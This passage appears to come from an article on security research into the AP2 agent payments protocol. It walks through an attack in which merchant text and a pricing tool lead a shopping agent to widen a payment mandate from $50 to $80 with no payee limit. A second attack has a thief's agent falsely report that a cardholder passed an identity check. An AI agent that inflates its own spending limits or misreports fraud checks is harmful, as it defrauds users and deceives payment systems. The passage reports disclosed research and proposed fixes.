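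1. The agent includes a helper model that compares each proposed mandate with the user's request. An update to the helper's prompt has told it to accept differences that the circumstances seem to justify.
2. The merchant's terms claim that a $50 purchase may need authorization for up to $80, and that the payee will be settled at checkout.
3. The merchant's pricing tool returns a range of $50 to $80 and no payee. The agent copies this into the open mandate, which now allows $80 to anyone.
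4. The helper accepts the merchant's explanation and gives no warning.
5. The Trusted Surface shows the $80 maximum and the missing payee limit as normal headroom for a $50 purchase, and the user approves.
6. The merchant charges $80 for the same camera, and every check passes.

The scenario assumes that the user approves, so it doesn't measure how often real shoppers would. It also requires both a badly written update and a dishonest merchant. But it exposes a weakness in AP2 itself. The shopping agent drafts the mandates, and the specification leaves open how it should turn the user's request into limits. The agent, a potential attacker, therefore writes the first version of its own restrictions, and the user may be the only one who checks them.

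Aviv and colleagues propose that merchant text may supply a price but never justify raising a limit. The Trusted Surface would show the exact maximum, flag a missing payee limit, and reject any amount above the user's limit. To do this, it must get the user's limit from a source other than the agent. The simplest way is for the user to type "$50" directly into the Trusted Surface.

Another of their demonstrations involves the fraud information sent with a payment. Under the specification, the Trusted Surface collects this information, but in AP2's sample code the agent fills it in. A thief with a stolen card could run their own agent and have it report that the cardholder had already passed an extra identity check. If the wallet and the payment processor believed the report, they would skip the real check. The researchers propose accepting this information only if an authorised source has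 signed it.

### Has AP2 changed since?

Version 0.2 of AP2, from April 2026, added support for purchases made while the user is absent and stronger protection against the reuse of old mandates. At the same time, Google gave AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* still described version 0.2 in late August 2026, and further work was due in FIDO's technical groups.

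Louck and colleagues reported the lookup attack to Google, which accepted it as a bug of moderate severity and assigned an engineer. When they published in September 2026, the fix was in progress and the attack still worked on the sample software. Google was still reviewing their separate report on false product claims.
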